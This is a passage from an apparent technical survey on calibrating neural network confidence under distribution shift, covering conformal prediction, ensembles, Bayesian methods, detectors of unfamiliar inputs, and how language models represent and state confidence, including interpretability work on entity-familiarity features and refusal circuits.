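They argue that matching the whole distribution of inputs is unnecessary. If a network is calibrated on the old data, it stays calibrated on the new data as long as the answers at each confidence level are right equally often in both. In symbols, for every confidence s,

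E_old[P(correct | x) | confidence = s] = E_new[P(correct | x) | confidence = s]

So a shift doesn't always damage calibration. In one of their examples, the input x is a single number, the true probability of a class is 1 − |x|/2, and the model's estimate is 1 − x²/4. At both x = −1 and x = 1, the estimate is 75% and the true probability is 50%. If the inputs shift from mostly negative to mostly positive, the calibration error stays the same.

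The method adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the two sides of the equation differ. Since the new inputs have no labels, a second classifier on top of the same network estimates the true probabilities. In the hardest test, a LeNet was trained on two sets of handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers. The ECE was 61.9% with ordinary training, 61.3% with temperature scaling and 21.5% with the new loss. A correction that used labels from the house numbers reached 1.03%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the second classifier, which estimates probabilities for house numbers from features the network learned from handwritten digits.

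Both approaches fail if the relation between inputs and labels changes, as it would if a hospital started sending home pneumonia patients who have asthma. Every weight would be 1, so the predicted risk would stay low.

Yu and colleagues' multi-domain temperature scaling fits a separate temperature for each of several known conditions, then uses linear regression to predict a temperature for each new image from its features. They calibrated a ResNet-50 on microscope images of cells from four experimental conditions and tested it on 14 others. The average ECE was 26.2% without correction, 13.8% with a single temperature and 5.3% with their method. The gain was much smaller for photographs of landmarks, where ECE fell from 10.8% with a single temperature to 9.8%. In their main ImageNet test, they calibrated on clean images and on the mildest and most severe corruptions, then tested on the levels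 in between, which is easier than handling an entirely new kind of corruption.

*TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) uses no examples of the shifted data. It measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, and converts this distance into a trust weight between 0 and 1 that never increases with distance. As trust falls, the output moves from the network's logits to a fallback that the engineer chooses. By default, the fallback is based on the average and spread of the logits on the training data.

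TrustMix uses ordinary held-out examples, some more unusual than others, to learn how fast trust should fall. Removing the most unusual examples typically made results on shifted data much worse than removing the same number at random.

| Network and data | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, TrustMix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16, clean ImageNet | 5.8% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| ViT-B/16, severe corruption | 2.8% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
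| WideResNet, clean CIFAR-100 | 6.3% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| WideResNet, severe corruption | 28.8% | 22.5% | 19.2% |

On corrupted ImageNet images, temperature scaling more than tripled the ViT's calibration error. The ViT was probably underconfident on clean images, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence, while corruption lowered its accuracy. TrustMix avoided this, but its leads over the uncorrected ViT on corrupted images and over temperature scaling on corrupted CIFAR-100 images were within the margin of error, and an ECE of 19% is still large.

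TrustMix depends on distance being a good predictor of error. The rank correlation between distance and the network's loss was 0.39 on ImageNet, but only 0.08 on a task of predicting a ship engine's power. TrustMix would probably do little for unfamiliar inputs that share their features with the training data, such as Li and colleagues' dogs. It is better suited to the magnified inputs that Hein and colleagues studied, as long as magnifying an input also moves its features away from the training data.

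### Returning a set of answers

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of correcting the probabilities, and it guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. In the simplest version, an engineer who wants 90% coverage starts with 99 held-out labelled examples. The score of each is

s = 1 − (probability the network gave to the correct label)

The engineer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is at or below that threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 20%, so for probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% it is {cat, dog}.

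The guarantee holds because the new example's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls in the first 90 at least 90% of the time. Whenever it does, the correct label is in the set. The guarantee doesn't require calibrated probabilities or even an accurate network, though a poor network produces large sets.

The argument requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the 100 examples is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. If the new example comes from a different distribution, its score may tend to be higher than the others, and the guarantee no longer applies. Ziomek and colleagues make the same point about conformal methods under distribution shift.

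Like calibration, the guarantee is an average over inputs. Suppose the prediction sets contain the right answer for 94% of familiar inputs and 14% of unfamiliar ones. Coverage would be 90% if 5% of inputs were unfamiliar, but would fall to 14% if all of them were.

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani, Barber and others introduced in 2019 (cited by Yu and colleagues), restores the coverage guarantee under covariate shift. It gives each held-out score its importance weight w(x), gives the new input its own weight, and finds the threshold from the weighted ranking. Coverage is again at least 90% on average over the new distribution, if the weights are right and the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed.

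When the old data are too thin, this method returns every label, which amounts to abstaining. Suppose the 99 held-out examples each have a weight of 1 and the new input has a weight of 12. The new input then holds 12/111 of the total weight, or 10.8%. This is more than the 10% of cases the guarantee allows the set to miss, so the method has to include every label. But this safeguard works only if someone knows the weight. If an engineer wrongly assumes a weight of 1, the set will look as precise as any other.

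### Known and unknown shifts

If engineers know what has changed and can label some examples from the new conditions, recalibration can make confidence match accuracy on average under those conditions. Recalibrating a classifier that is right on 34% of cloudy images won't make it any better at recognising them, but its average confidence would fall to about 34%, low enough for a sensible decision rule to pass most of these images to a person. If the new examples are unlabelled, getting the same result requires assuming that the labels still relate to the inputs as before, which those examples can't confirm.

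No method can guarantee calibrated confidence under an unknown shift. Suppose the data available before deployment are identical in two situations, but the network will classify 94% of the unfamiliar inputs correctly in the first and only 14% in the second. Any correction based on the earlier data gives the same confidence in both, so the network's average confidence must be wrong by at least 40 percentage points in one of them. A cautious fallback limits the harm in the second situation, but in the first it makes the system abstain on many inputs it would have classified correctly.

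## Ensembles, Bayesian methods and detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Recalibration needs either data from the new conditions or an assumption about them. Two other approaches check each input for signs that the prediction may be unreliable. The first compares the outputs of several networks, which should differ where the training data do not determine the answer. The second scores how unfamiliar each input seems, and the system abstains when the score passes a threshold.

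### Doubt and disagreement

Suppose two networks classify the same photograph. One gives 99% to "cat" and the other gives 99% to "dog", so on average each animal gets 50%. Two networks that each give 50% to both animals have the same average. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the first pair to doctors who give contradictory diagnoses, and the second to doctors who all say they are too uncertain to make one.

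Only the first pair shows epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce. The second pair might have been given a photograph too blurry for anyone to label. More training data would not remove that kind of uncertainty, which is called aleatoric.

Entropy separates the two cases. It measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

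It is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. If p_m is the output of network m and p̄ is the average over M networks, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, which estimates the aleatoric part. The remaining term, I, is the epistemic part. It is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network, which is how much knowing the network used would reduce uncertainty about the label, on average.

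| First network | Second network | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% cat | 99% dog | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 50% cat | 50% cat | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 99% cat | 99% cat | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The last row would be the same if the photograph showed an airplane. The formula measures disagreement between the networks, so it reveals a gap in their training only if that gap leads them to give different answers.

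*Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) uses the term "epistemic uncertainty" differently, relating it to how unusual the input is. By this definition, a screwdriver shown to a classifier of cows and camels has high epistemic uncertainty even if every network in an ensemble calls it a cow.

### Training several networks

A deep ensemble is the simplest way to get several answers. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, give this recipe:

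1. Choose a proper loss, such as cross-entropy.
2. Train five networks of the same design on the whole training set, each with different random starting weights and the examples in a different random order.
3. For a new input, average the five sets of probabilities.

"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" also suggests training on adversarial examples as an optional step. Giving each network its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, is common with other kinds of model, but it made the results worse. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks do better with more data.

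Five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one. On ImageNet, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten, so most of the improvement came from the first five networks.

Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one network. Dropout is a training method that reduces overfitting by setting randomly chosen units to zero at each step, and engineers normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on. They run the same input through the network many times with different units set to zero, average the outputs, and use their spread to measure uncertainty. A network already trained with dropout needs no retraining, and the runs can happen in parallel.

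In one demonstration, networks trained on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air above Hawaii had to make a prediction far outside the period covered. The ordinary network confidently gave a senseless value. With dropout left on during prediction, the value was still senseless, but repeated predictions varied widely enough to serve as a warning.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared dropout with ensembles by training on handwritten digits and testing on letters. Dropout classified some letters as digits with almost complete confidence. The ensemble's uncertainty about letters rose much faster as they added networks.

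### Averaging over all plausible weights

Both methods approximate a Bayesian network, which keeps a whole probability distribution over its weights instead of one best setting. The engineer starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each setting θ before any data. The training data D turn the prior into a posterior, which favours settings that fit the data. The prediction averages over all of them:

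p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

A smaller problem shows why this should help with unfamiliar inputs. Suppose N training examples lie near a new input and S of them are cats. Grefsrud and colleagues give the Bayesian estimate of the probability of a cat as

(S + c) / (N + 2c)

where c sets the strength of a prior centred on 50%. With c = 1, the estimate is 50% when there are no examples nearby, 67% after a single cat and 99% after 98 cats out of 98. As c approaches zero, the estimate after one cat approaches 100%. The prior matters most where data are scarce, which is where an unfamiliar input lies.

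With millions of weights, nobody can compute the integral exactly. One approximation draws many settings of the weights from the posterior, which takes a lot of computation. Another fits a simple distribution to the posterior, which according to Gal and Ghahramani doubles the number of parameters and takes longer to train. Treating only the last layer this way takes less computation. Even an exact calculation would depend on the prior, and it is hard to say what a prior over weights implies about how a network classifies pictures of airplanes.

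### Gains under shift

In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, Li and Hoiem measured how much these methods help when the classes stay the same but the examples are of a new kind. For instance, they trained a classifier on some breeds of cat and dog and tested it on other breeds. The table shows how much each method reduced cross-entropy on the unfamiliar examples compared with a single uncorrected network. All three methods include temperature scaling.

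| Task | Unfamiliar examples | Temperature scaling alone | Bayesian model using dropout | Ensemble of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat or dog | New breeds | 30% | 26% | 46% |
| Gender from a face | Under 18 or over 59 | 26% | 26% | 33% |
| Kind of animal | New species | 23% | 24% | 32% |
| Objects in a photograph | A similar collection | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The ensemble did best on every task, as ensembles usually did in Ovadia and colleagues' tests on damaged photographs. On new breeds it cut the loss from 0.423 to 0.229. Dropout, which also requires repeated runs, was no better than temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one number. The ensemble was still too confident, with an ECE of 4.2% on new breeds and 0.2% on familiar ones. Li and Hoiem also trained a single network to imitate the ensemble, which would have avoided the tenfold computation at prediction time, but it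 did not consistently beat temperature scaling.

These gains may not come from disagreement among the networks. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The networks disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones, but each network was also less certain about the shifted images. When the individual networks were equally uncertain about familiar and shifted images, they disagreed nearly as much on one as on the other. Disagreement therefore added almost no information about whether an image was familiar beyond what the individual networks' uncertainty already provided.

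They also found that one wider network matched an ensemble of four smaller ones and improved on largely the same images. An engineer with a fixed budget might therefore do just as well with a single large network. However, the shifted images in these tests always belonged to the known classes, so the results don't show what happens when a cat-dog classifier is given a picture of an airplane.

How much the networks in an ensemble disagree also depends on settings that engineers usually choose for other reasons, such as the size of the training steps. Heiss and colleagues therefore correct the disagreement separately. They first divide every network's logits by a number c₁, as in temperature scaling, and then multiply each network's distance from the average logits by a second number c₂. They choose both numbers to minimise cross-entropy on held-out data.

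With two networks, two classes, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2, the correction changes logit gaps of 4.0 and 4.2 on a familiar input to 3.9 and 4.3, so average confidence stays at 98%. On an unfamiliar input, it changes gaps of 1 and 7 to −2 and 10, which lowers average confidence from 87% to 56%. A single temperature could not lower confidence this much on the unfamiliar input without also lowering it on the familiar one. On six text-classification tasks, the method reduced cross-entropy by up to 15% compared with existing corrections, and an ensemble of five could beat one of up to 50 that used only temperature scaling. But if two networks have the same gap, there is no difference between them for c₂ to enlarge.

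### When every network makes the same error

The networks in an ensemble usually share the same training data, loss and design. In the earlier example of dogs photographed mostly on grass, all five networks may learn to use the grass and give 99% to "dog" for a cat on a lawn. The total uncertainty would then be 0.08 bits, none of it epistemic.

In a mild example from Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' test on letters, the networks' predictions agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a handwritten 1, and differed more on letters that looked less like digits.

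Grefsrud and colleagues give a more striking example. Their artificial data are points in a plane, and the probability of each class depends only on the distance from the centre. Most training points lie within 30 units of the centre, but the researchers tested each method on points 700 to 1,000 units away. The ensemble and the dropout network put the probability of the second class near 100%, with almost no uncertainty, although the ensemble's estimates diverged in one run. A Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that works directly with functions instead of weights, stayed near 50% with high uncertainty.

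They generated two datasets from known formulas, so the right answer at that distance can be calculated. Practically every point that far out would belong to the second class in one dataset and to the first class in the other. The networks all predicted the second class both times, so in the latter dataset they were all almost completely certain of the wrong answer. Hein and colleagues' ray theorem explains the certainty, because averaging ReLU networks that all become certain of the same class does not reduce that certainty.

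Ensembles are better at catching errors that only one member makes than errors that several members share. Nakkiran's adversarial examples, for instance, rarely fooled a second network, so the other members of an ensemble would usually outvote the fooled one. An ensemble offers less protection against standard attacks, which often fool several networks at once.

### Scoring the input

A detector reduces each input to one number and compares that number with a threshold. Engineers often set the threshold so that 95% of held-out familiar inputs pass, and the system abstains on any input that fails.

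The simplest score is the network's own confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested it on images, text and speech. An AUROC of 50% is chance:

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC | Average confidence on unfamiliar data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes and noise | 96% | 74% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes and noise | 90% | 63% |
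| Film reviews | Other kinds of review | 94% | 63% |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 90% | 91% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed letters | 85% | 92% |
| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |

An average confidence of 91% on pure noise makes no sense as a probability. The score still worked for detecting noise because the network was usually even more confident about real digits, and detection depends only on the ranking. The score also separated right answers from wrong ones on familiar data, with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10. The weakest result was for weblogs, which Hendrycks and Gimpel describe as unusually close to the training text.

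Other detectors measure how far an input's final-layer features lie from those of the training data. One version averages the distance to the nearest few stored examples. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, uses the average features μ_c of each class:

distance = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Here f is the input's feature vector and Σ describes how much the training features vary around their class averages. If the features have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10 in another, a difference of 5 from a class average counts as 25 in the first direction and 0.25 in the second. A magnified input that gets near-certain confidence from a ReLU network can still be far from every class average, so this method can detect errors that the confidence score does not reveal.

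If a model abstains whenever an unfamiliarity score passes a threshold, the decision doesn't depend on how easy the input is to classify. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz instead turn the score into an extra logit for "none of these", an option that softmax otherwise lacks. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and rabbit and an extra logit of 3, the cat gets 24% and "none of these" gets 64%. They fit the extra logit without unfamiliar data by relabeling the most unusual 5% of held-out familiar inputs as "none of these". This method beat the plain threshold on several ImageNet benchmarks, though it can't add information about unfamiliarity that the original score lacks.

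### Density models and smooth pictures

Density models can fail to detect unfamiliar images, although modeling the inputs themselves seems more direct. A density model learns p(x), which is how likely each possible image is under the training distribution, and the system rejects images with a low value. Researchers have repeatedly found that such models assign higher values to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

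One reason is that the point with the highest density can be nothing like a typical sample. Suppose a picture has 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Nearly every such picture lies about √3072, or 55, units from the centre. The centre, a uniform grey image, has a density about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher than a typical picture, but it practically never occurs. Real pixels aren't independent, but the same mismatch can arise.

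A second reason, described by Li and colleagues, is that common density models concentrate more on the relation between neighbouring pixels than on what the picture shows. A smooth picture of something new can therefore be easier to predict than a detailed picture of something familiar. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from pictures, and Li and colleagues found that one trained on ImageNet often accurately restored photographs of textures it had never trained on. As a detector of unfamiliar pictures, it failed badly on those textures, though it did reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals.

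The third reason would remain even with a perfect model. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

and a density model supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues use an example where familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values 2 and −2 have the same familiar density, so the detector gives them the same score. But the ratio is 7.4 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2, a difference of a factor of about 3,000. They also deliberately made a density model of ImageNet features fit the familiar data less well, and its ability to detect unfamiliar images improved.

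### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues extend this objection to almost every detector in use. These detectors are meant to identify inputs that come from a different distribution. Confidence scores instead measure how unsure the network is about which known label to give, and distance scores measure how unusual the input's features are. Inputs from a different distribution often do get unusual scores, but nothing in training ensures this.

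The Mahalanobis distance failed to identify dogs as unfamiliar in the earlier example of a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, although the network classified those three classes with 95% accuracy. Confidence failed in a similar test, where a small network trained on automobiles and trucks classified dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it did real trucks.

Li and colleagues trained the linear classifier described earlier, which they call an "oracle", on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. They attribute its errors to features that are the same for both kinds of input. The Mahalanobis method makes further errors because its distance also includes features that don't help to tell them apart. Using unfamiliar examples to select the most useful directions in feature space raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions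 for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't choose them in advance.

The oracle is linear and uses only the last layer of features, so it is not quite the absolute limit they take it for. A curved boundary or features from an earlier layer might separate some of the inputs it confuses. The test still shows that the difficulty isn't only a poor choice of score.

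Across 14 ImageNet models and three unfamiliar datasets, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were unfamiliar, such a threshold would reject about 34 of them along with 495 familiar inputs, so only about 6% of its rejections would be correct. The three datasets are harder than most of those Hendrycks and Gimpel used, which explains much of the difference from their results.

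Li and colleagues argue against using ensembles and Bayesian methods to detect unfamiliar inputs, because epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited data, the posterior would settle on one set of weights, leaving no uncertainty about them, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In their experiment, a Bayesian last layer became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as its training set grew, until it was about as good as an ordinary last layer.

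The argument is stronger for a last layer than for a whole network. It assumes that enough familiar data will eventually determine a single function. If every training photograph of a dog also shows grass, more such photographs will never determine whether to rely on the dog or the grass, so a full Bayesian network could stay uncertain. An ensemble would show that uncertainty only if some of its members learned to use the dog, but training may lead them all to rely on the grass.

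One can also object that unfamiliarity isn't always what matters, since a user who wants to avoid confident errors cares whether the answer is wrong. Li and colleagues count it as a failure that familiar ImageNet photographs with several objects get high uncertainty, but abstaining on such a photograph may be sensible. They also report that a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another failed to flag about 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions as unfamiliar. The same three labels apply to those pairs, so the model could be right about them, and flagging them all would be no improvement. The objection doesn't apply to the dogs classified as trucks, where the model gave a wrong answer with high confidence.

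### Outliers and pretraining

Outlier exposure shows the network some unfamiliar inputs during training. Alongside the usual cross-entropy, the loss includes a term for a separate set of outliers, whose target is an equal probability for every class:

loss = cross-entropy on familiar examples + α × cross-entropy between the outputs on outliers and equal probabilities

With ten classes, the network learns to give an outlier a probability of about 10% for each class, as Hein and colleagues' networks did for noise. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with outliers from a larger photograph collection, which made it better at detecting most of the new classes they tried. It didn't get better at detecting handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers.

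Its accuracy also fell by more than 10% on pictures of the ten known classes that came from other collections or were corrupted. Training a network to give low confidence on strange pictures also lowers its confidence on strange pictures of known classes, such as cats.

Adding an explicit class for unfamiliar inputs has a similar limit. One network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It correctly put bottles and cans into the extra class, but not hamsters, which look more like porcupines than cups.

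Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many kinds of picture gives more general gains. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, 77% of the images in their hardest unfamiliar set passed the confidence threshold. With DINOv2, a much larger model pretrained on internet-scale data, 56% did, and thresholding the largest logit instead of the largest probability reduced this to 45%. Even for DINOv2, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect. Some gains from pretraining are less impressive than they look, because several of the best models had trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that contains the images the test treats as unfamiliar.

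### What a detector can learn from familiar data

Li and colleagues want future methods to estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) studied when familiar data alone are enough to learn a good detector. They proved that no learning method can succeed for every possible unfamiliar distribution in several general settings, including one where the familiar and unfamiliar distributions may overlap.

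Suppose the training data include some cats that look like foxes. In one city, the unfamiliar inputs are all airplanes, so a detector should accept anything that looks like a fox. In another, they are nearly all foxes, so it should reject most pictures that look like foxes. The training data are the same in both cities, so any detector learned from them must do badly in at least one.

Fang and colleagues also point out that the conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and they describe restricted settings where detection is learnable. An engineer who knows that a factory camera will only ever show known parts or an empty belt has a much easier problem than one who builds a car. The methods differ in what they assume about the unfamiliar inputs, and each one misses the errors that break its assumption:

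| Method | Question it answers | Data it needs | Confident errors it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest probability | Is the network unsure which known label to give? | Labelled familiar data | Inputs with strong features of a wrong class |
| Deep ensemble | Do separately trained networks disagree? | Labelled familiar data | Errors that all the networks share |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Does the output change when random units are zero? | Labelled familiar data and a network trained with dropout | Errors that remain whichever units are zero |
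| Bayesian network | Do plausible settings of the weights disagree? | Labelled familiar data and a prior | Errors shared by the plausible settings, or hidden by a poor approximation |
| Feature distance | Are the features far from the training features? | Features of familiar data, and class labels for some versions | New classes whose features overlap with known ones |
| Density model | Is the input likely under a model of familiar data? | Familiar inputs without labels | Smooth or simple pictures of new things |
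| Outlier exposure | Does the input resemble the outliers used in training? | Labelled familiar data and a set of outliers | New inputs unlike those outliers |

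## Confidence in language models

The methods so far compute confidence from a network's outputs or internal signals. A language model can also state its confidence in words. This is convenient for users, but the stated confidence may not agree with the model's own probabilities, and both may differ from how often the model is right.

### Three kinds of confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. Engineers can multiply or average the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote to score the whole answer, but this score measures how likely the wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. For example, a model that always names Canberra as the capital of Australia might write "Canberra" 60% of the time and "It's Canberra" 40% of the time, so neither wording would have a very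 high probability.

An engineer can measure a language model's confidence by sampling several answers to the same question, grouping those with the same meaning, and using the largest group's share of the samples as the confidence. On a multiple-choice test where the answer is a single letter, this share estimates the probability the model assigns to that letter, so the two are nearly equal. Sampling takes several times as much computation as generating one answer, and it can't reveal a falsehood that the model repeats every time.

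Stated confidence is the number, such as "80%", that a model writes when asked how sure it is. The model generates this number like any other text, and learning to predict text does not require the number to match the model's accuracy.

### How well each one tracks accuracy

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) cites earlier findings that token probabilities in question answering generally match the chance that the answer is right. However, *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 31.8% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model, when answering questions using supplied documents. Accuracy tended to rise with the average token probability, but many wrong answers had an average above 80%.

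Results for stated confidence range from excellent to useless. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models the same 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 95.6% for one model and 93.7% for the other. Using agreement with three extra answers as the measure of confidence gave only 76.5% and 79.0%. But the models made just nine and eight errors, so these figures are imprecise, and three extra answers allow only a coarse measure of agreement. In six of the 17 errors, all three extra answers repeated the mistake.

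Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) also found, on 17 tasks, that agreement among sampled answers started out worse than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, and lagged behind as they drew more samples (*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*).

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on a more unusual task, matching answers to their writers' ages, and found that the models' stated confidence barely predicted whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5. It was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, which means they were more confident on average when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 gave a confidence of about 88% nearly every time. Overall, confidence varied more with the model than with whether the answer was right. Confidence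 may be more reliable on trivia because a model has either learned a fact or not, while any guess about a writer's age is uncertain.

A model's stated confidence also depends on how the prompt is worded. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts to ask for confidence in the same answers, it changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. With a threshold of 80%, this would have changed 4% to 9% of decisions to answer or abstain.

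### What post-training changes

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. It usually includes fine-tuning on example conversations, followed by reinforcement learning. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4 among the evidence that models trained with reinforcement learning are overconfident.

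Changing a language model's objective from cross-entropy to a reward for correct answers gives one reason to expect overconfidence. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, so a base model minimises it by giving each possible continuation its true probability. A reward for correct answers instead favours always giving the most probable answer. Suppose the evidence supports one answer with a probability of 70% and another with 30%. A model that gives them in those proportions is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a model that always gives the first answer is right 70% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the model's probability of giving the first answer towards 100%, although that answer is right only 70% of the time.

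Post-training seems to preserve the information needed to tell true statements from false ones. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) trained a simple classifier to make this distinction using the internal signals of the Llama 3.1 8B base model. When applied to the post-trained versions, it performed within four percentage points of classifiers trained on those versions' own signals on all six test sets. Post-training may therefore harm the model's probabilities and stated confidence more than the signals behind them.

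### Features for familiar names

A model could use internal signals to decide whether to answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such signals in Gemma 2, a family of open models. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. If the model got at least two facts about a name right, they counted the name as known, and if it got everything wrong, as unknown. They then used sparse autoencoders to split the model's signals into separate features, and scored each feature by

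share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

Some features responded almost only to known names and others almost only to unknown ones, across all four kinds of name. One of the features for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan" but not to "Michael Jordan", and to the invented film "20 Angry Men" but not to "12 Angry Men". The best of these features were in the middle layers.

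To find out whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers changed them while the model was running. If x is the vector of signals at some layer and d is the direction of a feature, they replaced x with

x + αd

Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-weight chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made the model decline much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature could make it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist.

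The features came from the base model, so post-training apparently reused an existing signal instead of creating a new one. The unknown-name feature also made later parts of the model, which normally retrieve facts about the name, attend less to it. However, α made the added vector about twice as long as x, a much stronger push than a small natural variation. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

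### The "can't answer" circuit

In 2025 Anthropic described how such features work together in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, tracing how much each feature contributed to other features and to the next word. One prompt asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, and the model didn't recognise the name. Claude continued the sentence with "pickleball" as a base model but declined to answer as an assistant.

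The traces suggest that the assistant declines to answer by default. The format of a conversation with a user activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further. When a name is familiar, features for known names and known answers suppress both groups, and the model answers. For Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive, and Claude answered "basketball".

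A language model can give a false answer when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. Asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined. Karpathy's name had weakly activated several of the known-answer features. When the researchers suppressed these features, the "can't answer" features grew stronger and Claude eventually declined. Conversely, activating the known-answer features for the unfamiliar name Batkin made Claude name a seemingly random sport.

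This is good evidence about why Claude answered instead of declining, but turning off the default only partly explains the false answer. Claude's choice of paper depended on other associations, such as the one between Karpathy and deep learning. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' natural activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The circuit also wouldn't prevent a false answer that the model had learned as a fact, because the known-answer features should then be active.

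Later tests support the role of familiarity but show that it is a crude signal. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found that the familiarity signal gave similar scores to obscure real people and invented people. Gemma 4 12B declined to answer in all five attempts for 24 of 42 invented athletes, 28 of 42 obscure real ones and 7 of 42 famous ones. Smaller models could often recognise a name without having learned much about the person, the same combination that led to the error about Karpathy.

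*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) changed the familiarity signal in the same Gemma model. A strong push towards "unfamiliar" made the model decline every question about famous athletes, and a push towards "familiar" made it answer every question about unknown ones. But a push along a separate direction in a later layer could stop the model from declining without changing the familiarity signal. Among the unknown names, the familiarity signal also didn't predict which questions the model declined. So the decision to decline depends on more than familiarity. Gemma was the only model in the study that declined often enough to test, which suggests that a model can have a familiarity signal but no decision rule that uses it.

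Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal that would predict errors when a model did answer a question. In an earlier Gemma model, the best feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 73.2%, which is well above chance but would still leave many confident errors undetected. The feature was also active in ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown facts, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

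### Neurons that lower confidence

Other parts of a language model change its confidence without affecting which answer it prefers. Stolfo and colleagues studied entropy neurons, which are in the last layer of neurons before the output. These neurons have large weights, but the final step that turns signals into logits removes almost all of what they add, so they at first seem to have no effect.

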